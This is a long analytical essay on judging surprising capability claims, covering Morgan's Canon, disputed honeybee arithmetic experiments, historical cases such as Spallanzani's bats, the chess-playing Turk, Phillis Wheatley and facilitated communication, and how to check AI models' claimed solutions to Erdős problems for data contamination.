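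The Conservative and Restraining Canons both put the burden of proof on whoever credits an animal with the higher capacity, but only the Conservative Canon accepts the lower explanation when the evidence favors neither. Researchers don't always distinguish the two canons. In 2009 the psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote discussed whether animals have metacognition, which is knowledge of their own mental states, such as whether they remember something. They wrote that "the burden of proof favors primary representations", meaning explanations without metacognition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded in 2008 that animals probably lack metacognition. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because Carruthers accepted a lower explanation on the grounds that it was possible.

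### Which explanation is simpler?

People who defend the Canon by appealing to simplicity have to say what they are counting. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal point out that we could count evolutionary changes. Suppose people and chimpanzees behave the same way when solving a puzzle, and we know that people do it by reasoning about causes. If chimpanzees do too, the capacity may have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If chimpanzees merely associate actions with rewards, two different mechanisms may have had to evolve separately. Crediting chimpanzees with the higher capacity would then require fewer evolutionary changes.

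We could also judge an explanation's simplicity by how many assumptions it makes about the animal's past. An animal that learns by association usually needs some experience of the task or of something like it. If nobody saw it get that experience, explaining its success by association may require more guesswork than crediting it with a higher mental ability.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defends the Canon on different grounds. Researchers already know that simple kinds of learning are widespread, she argues, so they should expect to find them in the next species they study. Carruthers similarly argues that metacognition is probably rare, because it is demanding and because an animal needs ordinary reasoning before it can reason about its own mind. Both arguments concern prior probabilities, and they may well be right about a particular species. Fitzpatrick agrees that metacognition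 is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's brain.

But a capacity needn't be rare just because it depends on another one. Suppose that out of 100 species of monkey, 90 can reason about the world, and 60 of those can also judge their own memories. Ordinary reasoning is necessarily more common, but a species that can reason is still twice as likely to have metacognition as to lack it. We would need the real numbers, which Fitzpatrick says research on metacognition is too young to provide.

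If both explanations predict the observed behaviour equally well, the likelihood ratio is one, and the behaviour gives us no reason to change our minds. Someone with good grounds for giving the higher explanation a low prior may still doubt it, but anyone else should say that they don't know. Fitzpatrick's main objection to the Conservative Canon is that it leads researchers to conclude that an animal lacks an ability when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

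Fitzpatrick thinks the Restraining Canon is better but still unfair. Nobody can rule out every lower explanation, because a determined critic can always invent another. An experimenter can only make the alternatives implausible. He also asks why only one side should have to do this. For much of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, and they didn't examine that assumption carefully because it was the default.

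Fitzpatrick recommends a rule he calls Evidentialism. We should accept an explanation only if the evidence gives us a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, whether those involve higher or lower cognitive processes. This holds both sides to the same standard of proof, much as Dare and Kingsbury recommend for inquiry in general.

He also argues that the Conservative Canon could discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell each other where food is. Meanwhile, critics could have said that the bees were just following the scent of bees returning from the food. This example counts against refusing to investigate a higher explanation, but it is weaker evidence against refusing to accept one, because von Frisch could have spent those decades testing his idea without believing it.

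### Two kinds of mistake

The Canon's defenders worry about anthropomorphism, the mistake of crediting animals with human traits they don't have. De Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, rejecting in advance the possibility that animals share traits with us. A scientist who calls a chimpanzee's laugh "vocalised panting" just to avoid the word "laugh" may be making this mistake.

In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner gave the name "anthropofabulation" to another mistake, judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. For example, someone might deny that an ape can plan because it gets distracted, forgetting how often people get distracted from their plans. Unlike anthropodenial, which is a mistake about animals, anthropofabulation begins with a mistake about people. A researcher can avoid it by giving people the same test.

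Defenders of the Canon reply that people are much more inclined to overestimate animals than to underestimate them. The psychologist M. Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy argues that the Canon therefore pushes researchers to design better experiments. The case of Clever Hans supports her, since many intelligent people watched the horse for months and went away convinced. But the history of conditioning shows that specialists can also underestimate animals for decades. We can't tell from a few famous cases which mistake is more common now, just as we can't tell from a few famous inventions how often experts wrongly call things impossible.

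Curry defends a milder version of the Canon, which he compares to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers disguised as a cannon to make the enemy hesitate. On his reading, Morgan wanted researchers to think twice before accepting the explanation that came to them most naturally. That advice is hard to object to, and it differs little from Evidentialism if researchers also think twice before accepting a lower explanation.

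The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another compromise, under which researchers who know that a species learns by association should rule out that explanation before crediting the species with something more sophisticated. Association is tested first because the species is known to be capable of it, not because it is simpler. The encyclopedia also reports a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, who didn't seem to see the Canon as a rule for preferring association to cognition. Some philosophers may therefore be attacking a rule that few researchers follow.

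The tests that exposed Hans didn't depend on any of these rules. Someone who at first believed in him could have run them, as Schillings did, and got the same results. An experimenter should test a lower explanation when it is reasonably probable and would account for the same performance, and should test a higher explanation under the same conditions when someone proposes a lower one.

### Can honeybees add?

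Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, report an experiment with 14 bees. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and saw a sample picture with one, two, four or five shapes on it. The bee had to add one if the shapes were blue and subtract one if they were yellow. It then flew into a second chamber and chose between two pictures, where the correct one led to sugar water and the wrong one to bitter quinine.

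The bees got better over 100 training choices, but they could have passed the training by memorising examples, as Crystal notes in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, a 2021 discussion by nine researchers about whether journals should publish such surprising results. The test therefore used a new shape and a sample of three, which the bees had never seen as a sample. Neither choice led to a reward. Each bee made ten choices in each of four tests.

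| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Training sample for which the wrong answer was right | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: 3 + 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 72.1% |
| Blue: 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 66.4% |
| Yellow: 3 − 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 63.6% |
| Yellow: 3 − 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 67.9% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, and all four results were significantly better than that. The design also counts against some shortcuts. In training, four was never the right answer with blue, and two was never the right answer with yellow, but every wrong answer in the test had been right for some other sample of the same colour. A bee that had memorised which numbers brought sugar with each colour should therefore have scored below 50 per cent. A bee that had learned only "blue means more" would have no reason to choose four over five, since both are more than three.

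A subtler shortcut is to use some visual feature that changes with the number of shapes. Howard and colleagues kept the total coloured area of each picture at about 10 square centimetres, so the bees couldn't go by the amount of colour. But dividing a fixed area among more shapes creates more edge. If a picture has *n* equal squares with a total area of 10, each square has sides of √(10/*n*), and the edges of all the squares add up to

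4*n* × √(10/*n*) = 4√(10*n*).

The total edge length is about 21.9 centimetres for three squares, 25.3 for four and 28.3 for five. A bee could look for a picture with slightly more edge than the sample, without counting. But Howard and colleagues report that edge length didn't consistently rise or fall with number in their pictures.

### The case against counting

MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of explanation in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*. They used pictures from an earlier experiment by Howard's group, in which bees had to choose the picture with more shapes or the one with fewer. Two features of the pictures rose closely with the number of shapes: the total length of the edges, and the spatial frequency, which measures how often light and dark alternate across the picture. The convex hull, which is the area inside a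 rubber band stretched around all the shapes, rose less closely.

MaBouDi and colleagues trained ten bees to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer. The bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time when they saw a new kind of shape. The experimenters then offered them pictures that all had two shapes, but some had more edge, a larger convex hull and a higher spatial frequency. A bee going by number alone should have had no preference. Instead, about two-thirds of the time, the bees trained on "more" chose the pictures with more of these features and the bees trained on "fewer" chose the others.

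In the last test, the bees chose between pictures with three shapes and pictures with two, but the pictures with two had more of the visual features. Their choices followed number only 37 per cent of the time. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a computer model with nine artificial neurons that responded to spatial frequency and could not represent number. It reproduced several results from the earlier experiment, including the ranking of an empty picture below a picture with one shape.

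This is good evidence that bees use visual features when they can, but weaker evidence that they can't use number. Pfungst removed the cue and left Hans with only the sum, and Hans failed. MaBouDi and colleagues instead removed the difference in number and left the visual features, or set the two against each other. They didn't show these bees pictures that differed in number but matched on all the visual features, which would be the closest equivalent to Pfungst's test. Such a test is very hard to design because holding one feature constant usually changes another.

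Buckner's warning also applies here. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment by Tali Leibovich and Avishai Henik in which adults compared numbers of dots. The experimenters made features such as size almost useless as a guide to number, yet those features still explained half of the variation in people's performance. If being influenced by dot size showed that a bee can't count, it would also show that people can't.

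The model also doesn't show which explanation is simpler. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, describe a circuit that can estimate the number of items in a picture from what a bee sees as it flies past them. If we counted neurons, the numerical explanation would be simpler, because its circuit has four and the other model has nine. But both models leave out much of what a real bee's eyes and brain do, so neither count fairly measures how hard the task is.

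Other critics accept that the bees noticed differences in quantity but object to the word "arithmetic". The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez suggests in The Christian Science Monitor's *Have you heard the buzz?* that the bees were telling quantities apart without understanding exact numbers. Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer, whose criticisms appear in the review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, wanted the test to include addition and subtraction problems with the same answer, such as 2 + 1 and 4 − 1, so that the two operations could be compared more fairly.

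In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, Howard's group claims only that bees can add or subtract one, and says more research is needed to find out whether they can do anything more complex. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which capacity "arithmetic" refers to, as it was when Bouillaud and du Moncel argued over whether a phonograph could speak.

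### The 2026 reanalysis

In April 2026, Howard's group and several colleagues replied to the criticism about spatial frequency. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stimuli that fit* that earlier calculations left out the low spatial frequencies, the coarse patches of light and dark that bees depend on most. This omission may have made spatial frequency seem to follow number more closely than it does for a bee. When they recalculated using the full range that bees can see, they concluded that the bees had been responding to number.

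Critics of animal research often accuse their opponents of seeing animals as human. Here the defenders of the bees made a similar complaint about the critics, who they say analysed the pictures without allowing for a bee's eyesight. Whether that complaint is right depends on optics, so citing Morgan can't settle it.

The authors have described their result in stronger and weaker terms. Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* quotes their paper as saying the finding "strongly suggests that bees were engaging in abstract numerical reasoning". *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), published by Apimondia, the international beekeepers' federation, concludes that some of the low-level visual explanations are "not sufficient".

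The weaker version fits the evidence better. If spatial frequency can't explain the bees' choices, its probability should be split between number and the other visual features, just as most of the probability taken from luck in our dog example went to an unnoticed cue. MaBouDi's bees could also have been following edge length or the convex hull. And number alone can't explain why those bees preferred some pictures of two shapes to others, however spatial frequency should be calculated.

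Other experiments better support the idea that bees use number. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* describes bees that learned one number and then saw two identical pictures of a different number, one on the left and one on the right. Which side they preferred depended on the number they had learned. Since the pictures were identical, a visual difference between them can't explain the preference. But the bees might have been arranging some other quantity from left to right, and the researchers think that bees handle number and size with a shared system. A 2026 preprint, *A numerical bias in honeybees*, reports that bees pay more attention to number than to cues of size and space, which is roughly the opposite of what MaBouDi and colleagues found.

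Those who claim that bees can count still have to explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred one pair of shapes to another. They could show that bees use number together with other cues, and that number still guides them when the other cues don't help. To support the claim about arithmetic, they also need to test bees on larger numbers and on problems such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. It would help if a separate group ran these tests, since all five researchers who published the 2019 experiment also worked on the reanalysis.

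Critics who prefer a visual explanation also bear a burden of proof. MaBouDi and colleagues tested a choice between more and fewer, which is easier than the task Howard's bees performed in 2019. Those bees had to remember a sample and then choose the picture with one more or one fewer element, depending on the sample's colour. A critic should name the visual feature that would let a bee pass all four tests, measure it in the pictures from that experiment, and predict which pictures would lead the bee to choose wrongly.

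MaBouDi and colleagues suggest a test that combines sight with another sense. In an experiment they cite, monkeys saw shapes and heard tones in a random order, then chose the picture with the same total number of squares. Tones have no edges or spatial frequency, so the monkeys couldn't have matched them to squares by those features. If a bee passed a similar test, its success would be hard to explain without number, though a bee that failed might still be able to count what it sees.

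## What can the historical analogies show?

People who argue about a new capability claim often compare it with an old one. Someone who thinks critics have been too hard on honeybees may mention bats, since zoologists misunderstood for more than a century how they fly in the dark. A critic may answer with Clever Hans. Each hopes the new dispute will end the way the old one did. Four cases show how far we can trust such comparisons. Bats do find their way by ear, and an enslaved teenager in Boston did write the poems published under her name. But a famous chess-playing machine couldn't play on its own, and when people without speech seemed to type their thoughts using a new method, the words were someone else's.

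### Bats in the dark

In 1793 the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that a captive owl flew into the walls when his candle went out, while bats flew without difficulty. When he put hoods on the bats, they bumped into things, so he wondered whether they needed their eyes after all. He then blinded some, and according to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*, they avoided obstacles as well as ever once they had recovered. He also blinded and released 52 bats from the cathedral bell tower in Pavia. Early on the fourth day he caught 48 bats there, including three of the blinded ones, and those three had eaten as many insects as the rest.

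Louis Jurine, a surgeon in Geneva, found that bats hit things when he plugged their ears with wax. Spallanzani suspected that they did so only because the wax upset them, so he made plugs with tiny brass tubes inside, as the University of Bristol describes. He could then compare bats that could hear through their plugs with bats that could not. Only the deafened bats flew badly, and he concluded that bats find their way by hearing.

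This seemed absurd, because a flying bat makes hardly any audible noise. Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 14.1* explains that nobody at the time could imagine a sound too high for human ears. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier preferred to think that bats had an unusually fine sense of touch. He had no evidence for this, and Spallanzani had already tested the idea by coating bats in varnish and flour paste, and they still flew skilfully. Cuvier's explanation nevertheless prevailed for over a hundred years, according to the University of Bristol. Bats do have touch-sensitive hairs on their wings, but Live Science's *Bats Fly By Feel, Too* reports that these help them control their flight.

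In 1920 the English physiologist Hamilton Hartridge suggested that bats listen for the echoes of their own high-pitched cries. *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats*, a review of the research, notes that nobody could check this for about two decades, until the physicist G. W. Pierce built a device that detected such sounds. Donald Griffin, a Harvard student, took his bats to Pierce in 1938. The device picked up plenty of sound when a bat sat in front of it, but almost none while the bats flew around the room. Gross (2005), in *Donald R. Griffin*, reports that the two men therefore suggested that bats used the sounds to communicate. Griffin (1998), in *Donald R. Griffin*, explains that a bat sends its cries forwards and the device detected only sounds from straight ahead, so he should have pointed it at an approaching bat.

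Griffin and another student, Robert Galambos, then hung a row of wires across a room and found that bats hit them about 36 per cent of the time, with or without blindfolds. Bats with plugged ears or closed mouths did much worse, but recovered when the experimenters unblocked their ears or mouths. *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills* adds that bats with sealed mouths were completely disoriented until a tiny crack appeared in the seal. Other scientists were very sceptical until they saw a film of the experiments or visited the laboratory. Griffin recalled that radar and sonar were still military secrets, and that most people found the idea of a bat doing anything similar "not only implausible but emotionally repugnant".

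Spallanzani had shown that bats need their ears but had not found out what they were listening to. A reader in 1800 might reasonably have withheld judgement about such a strange result. Cuvier instead adopted an explanation that had already failed a test.

### The chess-playing Turk

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, presented a life-sized figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. He opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience some clockwork, closed them and wound the machine up. The figure, known as the Turk, then played chess against a volunteer and usually won. A later owner, the showman Johann Maelzel, had it play Napoleon in 1809 and took it to the United States in 1826.

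Many people doubted that clockwork could respond to an opponent's unpredictable moves, and they suspected a hidden player. Edgar Allan Poe defended this explanation in his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, where he compared the Turk with the calculating machine that Charles Babbage was designing in England. Each step in a calculation follows from the one before, but chess players have to choose their moves, and Poe thought this proved that a mind must be controlling the Turk. He added that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a true machine would win every game, because whoever discovered how to make a machine play chess could extend the same principle until it always won.

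Both arguments are bad. A machine can answer any move by following a rule that specifies a reply to every position, and a poor rule can lose games. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that could win with a king and rook against a lone king, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

Poe also had better evidence. A man named Schlumberger travelled with Maelzel and helped pack the machine. People saw him before and after the Turk's performances but never during them. When he fell ill in Richmond, Virginia, the performances stopped until he recovered, which was close to a proper experiment.

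Maelzel never allowed a real test, such as having the Turk play while somebody sat with Schlumberger in another room. In 1827 two boys on a roof in Baltimore reportedly saw Schlumberger climb out of the cabinet after a show, and a local newspaper printed the story, but the debate went on. Fire destroyed the Turk in 1854. Three years later Silas Weir Mitchell, whose father had been its last private owner, published the secret. The player sat inside on a sliding seat, moved out of sight as the doors opened in turn, and worked the Turk's arm by candlelight. Magnets in the chess pieces let him follow his opponent's moves. Poe had been right that a man was hidden inside, but wrong to suppose that he sat up inside the figure and looked out through its chest.

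### Phillis Wheatley's poems

Phillis Wheatley was about seven years old when slave traders brought her from West Africa to Boston in 1761. The Wheatley family bought her, and their daughter tutored her. By her late teens she was publishing poems in the formal English style of the day. In 1772 a ship's captain tried to sell a book of them in London. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, quotes a letter in which the Boston merchant John Andrews says the captain failed because the people he approached didn't believe a Black writer had produced the poems.

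The rival explanation was that someone else had written Phillis Wheatley's poems. It was reasonable to check, since she had been learning English for only about eleven years and lived with educated people. But many of the doubters assumed that Africans couldn't write literature.

That October a British merchant and official, Thomas Wooldridge, tested her. Bell (2011) prints two accounts in *I asked if she could write on any Subject*. Wooldridge wrote to the Earl of Dartmouth, the new minister responsible for the American colonies, that he gave her the earl as a subject and she immediately drafted a poem and a letter while he watched. A New York newspaper reported in 1773 that she was busy that day, so she asked him to name a subject and return the next morning, when she wrote the piece in front of him.

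The difference matters, because someone could have composed a poem overnight for her to memorise. The historian David Waldstreicher suggests in the National Constitution Center's *The Odyssey of Phillis Wheatley* (2023) that she had probably started on the poem already, since she was looking for patrons and knew about Dartmouth's appointment. If so, she was a less remarkable improviser but still the author. There is also evidence besides Wooldridge's visit. She wrote about deaths, voyages and political events soon after they happened, and in a letter of 1774 that Brooks quotes, Deborah Cushing of Boston says that several ladies had persuaded Wheatley to compose pieces for them. A secret author would have had to keep up with these events and requests.

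Phillis Wheatley's book appeared in London in 1773. It included a statement in which eighteen prominent Bostonians, including Governor Thomas Hutchinson and the merchant John Hancock, said they believed she had written the poems. Gates (2003), in *Phillis Wheatley on Trial*, describes these men meeting to question her, though he says the details are lost and that he has "often imagined" them. Galison, in *21 July 1773*, reports the gathering as fact, while Waldstreicher says it never happened.

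The evidence favours Waldstreicher. The statement says that "some of the best Judges" had examined her, not that the signers had. Bell (2011), in *The Endorsement of Phillis Wheatley*, points out that an advertisement of February 1772 used very similar words, so any such examination took place months before the statement, and nobody knows who conducted it. Andrews wrote that Wheatley "had a paper drawn up & signd", which sounds more like collecting signatures than facing a panel. The signers also had less need than the Londoners to examine her. Waldstreicher notes that she knew most of them and had written poems about their relatives. According to Sullivan (2026), in *Constitutional Voices*, her biographer Vincent Carretta suspects that meeting her over the years had convinced them.

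Brooks also notes that the only dated copy of the statement she knows of gives 28 October 1772, when Boston's leading men were attending an emergency town meeting, and she suggests that Wheatley had it signed there. But this is evidence only against an examination on that day, and Gates wrote that the examination took place some time before 8 October. The lack of any record is a better argument, since a meeting between the governor, seventeen other well-known men and a famous young poet would probably have left some trace in letters or newspapers. The group examination is therefore probably a legend, and Wooldridge's visit is a better precedent to cite.

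Thomas Jefferson raised a different objection in the 1780s, in *Notes on the State of Virginia*. He conceded that religion had produced Wheatley but said it "could not produce a poet", and he called the works published under her name "below the dignity of criticism". He didn't say what a poem would need to count. He treated Ignatius Sancho, a Black Londoner whose letters had been published, similarly. He ranked Sancho below white letter-writers and added that even this ranking assumed nobody else had improved the letters, which he said would be hard to investigate.

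Jefferson called his belief that Black people were naturally inferior "a suspicion only" and said that a general conclusion would require many observations. But he had just discounted two of the best observations available to him. He set no standard that Wheatley could meet, and he raised a doubt about the other case without trying to check it.

### Facilitated communication

In the 1970s an Australian teacher, Rosemary Crossley, began helping people with severe disabilities to spell out messages by supporting their hands. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought the method, called facilitated communication, to the United States around 1990. A facilitator holds the hand or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person types. People whom psychologists had judged to have severe intellectual disabilities began to produce fluent sentences.

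The typists' families and teachers believed that the sentences revealed a hidden ability to read and write. Others doubted this, because many of the typists had apparently never learned to read, and suspected that the facilitators were choosing the letters without realising it. Some specialists were undecided. One, named Harris, told Education Week (1992) that he thought the method was helping some children but wasn't sure which, and asked for better studies.

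Researchers soon devised a check called a message-passing test. They told or showed the typist something that the facilitator didn't know, and asked the typist to type it. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and his colleagues tested twelve people with autism at an institution in New York State, together with nine facilitators. They chose the residents who seemed best at the method. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* describes how a T-shaped screen let them show one picture to the typist and another to the facilitator. When the pictures were the same, the pairs sometimes typed the right name. When the pictures were different, the pairs never typed the name of the typist's picture, but they did type names of pictures that only the facilitator had seen.

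Other tests also produced evidence against the method. In one, whose abstract appears on the website Behaviorist Book Club, an experimenter showed each of 23 participants a picture of a familiar object and named it while the facilitator was out of the room. The facilitator then returned to help the person type what it was.

Supporters replied that tests are stressful and unnatural, so people who can communicate may fail them. Anxiety could explain a blank page or a wrong answer, but not how someone types the name of a picture that only the facilitator has seen. In one classroom, researchers also built the test into the students' ordinary lessons, and the answers still depended on what the facilitator could see.

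Facilitators may be honest, as Hans's questioners were. *Controlled Studies*, a list compiled by critics of the method, describes five experiments in which facilitators assisted people who were secretly working with the experimenters. The facilitators produced correct answers that these people hadn't supplied, and produced more when they were allowed to touch the supposed typist.

A few studies have favoured the method. In 1996 Donald Cardinal, Darlene Hanson and John Wakeham reported that some students could pass on words their facilitators hadn't seen, especially after practice. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham’s 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a critic's reply, says that Cardinal has since denied that he meant to test authorship, although the article set out to do something very similar. A positive result from a few students would be important if other researchers could repeat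 it under strict controls. In the best-controlled tests, however, the words came from the facilitators.

These tests show that facilitated messages are a poor guide to what the people being helped wanted to say, but not that those people had nothing to say.

The method has nevertheless made a comeback, partly through newer versions in which the assistant holds up a board of letters instead of the typist's arm. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles* lists several recent papers defending the method. In 2021 Patrick Faure, Thierry Legou and Bruno Gepner used motion sensors to argue that one user was making the typing movements. Even if he was, somebody else may have been prompting his choice of letters, just as Hans moved his own hoof but relied on cues from his questioners.

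Other defenders say we should presume disabled people are competent. A teacher has good reason to do so, because a pupil who gets no books has little chance of learning to read. But the presumption doesn't establish who wrote a particular sentence, and someone who respects the typist should want to know.

In 2024 a popular podcast, *The Telepathy Tapes*, went further and presented non-speaking autistic people as mind-readers, because they could spell out words and numbers that only their helpers had seen. Wheeler's team had found the same pattern with its screen, and it is what we should expect if the helper is choosing the letters.

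### How the doubters argued

| Case | Claim | Reason for doubt | Rival explanation | Deciding evidence | Was the ability real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bats | They steer by hearing | They seem to fly in silence | Touch | They fail when they can't hear or call, and then recover | Yes |
| The Turk | A machine plays chess | Clockwork can't choose a move | A hidden player | No games without Schlumberger; the secret published in 1857 | No |
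| Wheatley | She wrote the poems | Beliefs about Africans | Another author | She wrote on a set subject before a witness | Yes |
| Facilitated communication | The disabled person writes | Earlier tests and little schooling | The facilitator chooses the letters | The typed word matches the facilitator's picture | No |

Poe and the Londoners who turned down Wheatley's book both assumed that whoever was credited with the feat couldn't have done it, and concluded that someone else must have. Poe was right and the Londoners were wrong, though neither had a good reason for thinking the feat impossible, and the argument can be no better than that reason.

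One counterexample is enough to make this point. If a critic says a success must be a trick because the performer couldn't have managed it, we can cite Wheatley and ask for other evidence of a trick. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* makes a broader comparison between the doubts about Wheatley, animals and AI language models.

But it doesn't follow that the critic is wrong. Someone who refuted Poe's argument about Babbage's machine in 1836 would have been correct, but Schlumberger would still have been in the cabinet. The opposite argument, that experts have rejected true claims before and so we should believe a claim they reject now, has the same weakness. It would have led to the truth about bats and to a mistake about facilitated communication.

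### Which cases people remember

In *How Scepticism Blocks Progress*, Guy Lyon Playfair, who wrote about poltergeists and telepathy, used the story of Cuvier and Spallanzani to criticise sceptics in general. Cuvier deserved criticism, but zoologists had no way of detecting ultrasound, and Spallanzani reached his conclusion by being sceptical of Jurine's wax plugs and of his own hoods.

We may have heard of Spallanzani's bats partly because the experts who rejected his findings were wrong. Outsiders who were wrongly rejected are easier to remember than those who were rightly rejected. Suppose that experts reject the claims of 1,000 outsiders, 20 of whom are right. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 980, their readers will think that 60 per cent of rejected outsiders were right, when only 2 per cent were.

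This is a selection effect. The reader sees only some of the cases, and whether a case gets seen depends on how it ended. We can write the distortion in the same form as Bayes' rule:

remembered odds = true odds × (chance of remembering a success ÷ chance of remembering a failure).

Here the true odds of success are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. People remember 75 per cent of the successes and about 1 per cent of the failures, so a success is 73.5 times as likely to be remembered. Multiplying 1/49 by 73.5 gives remembered odds of 1.5, or 15 to 10. A reader who knew the factor of 73.5 could divide by it to recover the true odds, but in practice nobody knows it because nobody has a list of the forgotten failures.

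Books about hoaxes and self-deception would mislead us in the other direction. They include the Turk, Clever Hans and facilitated communication, but not a poet who really wrote her poems, so their readers may come to think that surprising successes almost always have a disappointing explanation. We chose two cases of each kind for this report, so the even split doesn't show how often such claims are true.

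The date of the count matters too, as it did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. History of Information quotes Griffin's remark that only a small part of Spallanzani's work on bats became widely known. A historian listing vindicated outsiders in 1930 would probably have left Spallanzani out, and might have credited Cuvier instead.

Selection also makes ridicule look more significant than it is. Suppose experts laugh at 80 per cent of the outsiders who turn out to be right and 80 per cent of those who turn out to be wrong. Then we learn nothing about whether an outsider is right from the fact that experts laughed at him. If they laugh slightly more often at bad ideas, their laughter is weak evidence that he is wrong. But readers who know only the famous successes will see that experts laughed at most of them, and may take laughter as a sign that an outsider is right.

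### When a comparison can predict

A past case helps us predict a new one when the two share whatever produced the result. In letterboard methods, for example, the assistant usually knows what answer to expect and can move the board, much as the facilitator in facilitated communication can move a hand. The comparison therefore gives us good reason to assign a substantial prior probability to the assistant being the source of an untested letterboard message, though a message-passing test could lower it. The comparison would be a much worse guide to someone who types alone, with nobody nearby giving cues.

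Wheatley's case doesn't show whether a doubted typist is choosing the words, though the typist's supporters might prefer that comparison because people wrongly doubted Wheatley too. The doubt common to both cases is evidence about the doubters. In both, someone nearby could have been the real author, as Schlumberger was of the Turk's moves. Before Wooldridge's visit, an outsider who looked only for a possible helper couldn't have told Wheatley's case from the other two.

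The comparison with Wheatley is also weaker for animals and machines than for people. Many people her age had learned to write verse, so people needed a reason to think she couldn't, and her African birth wasn't a good one. Nobody in 1770 knew of a machine that could play chess, so people could doubt the Turk without being prejudiced. Someone who compares a machine with Wheatley has to explain why we should have expected the machine to have the ability.

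Historical analogies are often more useful for designing a test than for predicting its result. The Turk suggests checking where the assistants are during the performance. Spallanzani's brass tubes suggest checking whether a subject failed because of the missing sense or the discomfort of the experiment. Wheeler's two pictures are an especially good model because each explanation predicted a different answer. Someone who cites Wheatley on a typist's behalf could propose the test that Wooldridge gave her, with a new topic and no one present who might supply the words.

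## What else could explain a machine's success?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that its model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind these problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. He had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know about those papers. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the head of Google DeepMind, a rival company, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

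According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had first written that the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later explained in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. GPT-5 had found solutions that those mathematicians missed, which Bloom thought impressive enough, but Weil credited it with solving the problems itself.

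A machine may have succeeded because an earlier paper contained the answer, because people supplied the key steps, or because the test contained hints. The organisers may also have reported only the successes or marked the answers too generously. A doubter can check each of these explanations, but sometimes only the developer has the necessary records.

### Was the answer already there?

Data contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the material used to train an AI model. Because that material is vast and mostly private, a model may repeat an answer that nobody at the company has read. GPT-5 at least pointed to the papers it found. It is more worrying when a model presents a proof from an old paper as if it were new. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) calls this "subconscious plagiarism".

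Feng and colleagues ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Mathematicians examined the answers that passed the system's own screening and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those meaningfully addressed the problem. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed to be new. Within a week of posting the paper, Feng's team had moved Problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries.

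Eight out of 13 is about 60 per cent, so someone who hears that a model has solved an obscure open problem could reasonably start by assuming about a 60 per cent chance that somebody had already solved it. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, though. An earlier solution doesn't prove that the model copied it, since mathematicians also rediscover each other's results. Copying becomes much more likely if both proofs contain the same odd notation or the same unnecessary step.

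Contamination is a less plausible explanation when the problem is famous. Feng and colleagues concluded that their problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was well known and actively studied, so specialists would very likely have noticed a published refutation. A critic who says that the refutation of October 2026 came from the training data should explain why no specialist had noticed it before.

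Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* says that AI systems still mostly reuse techniques from the literature. This is an objection to the claim that a model invented a technique, but not to the claim that it solved a problem, since mathematicians also solve most problems with techniques they learned from others.

The most direct check is to search the training data for the answer. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search that finds nothing isn't conclusive, because the answer may be there in different words or another language. Outsiders can instead test the model on questions written after its training ended, provided the developer gives the right date and the model can't look anything up online.

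Problems that look new may already have been solved, so they need checking. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, removed one problem from an earlier version because its answer was already in the literature, and moved four that were solved during 2026 into a separate set for testing rediscovery.

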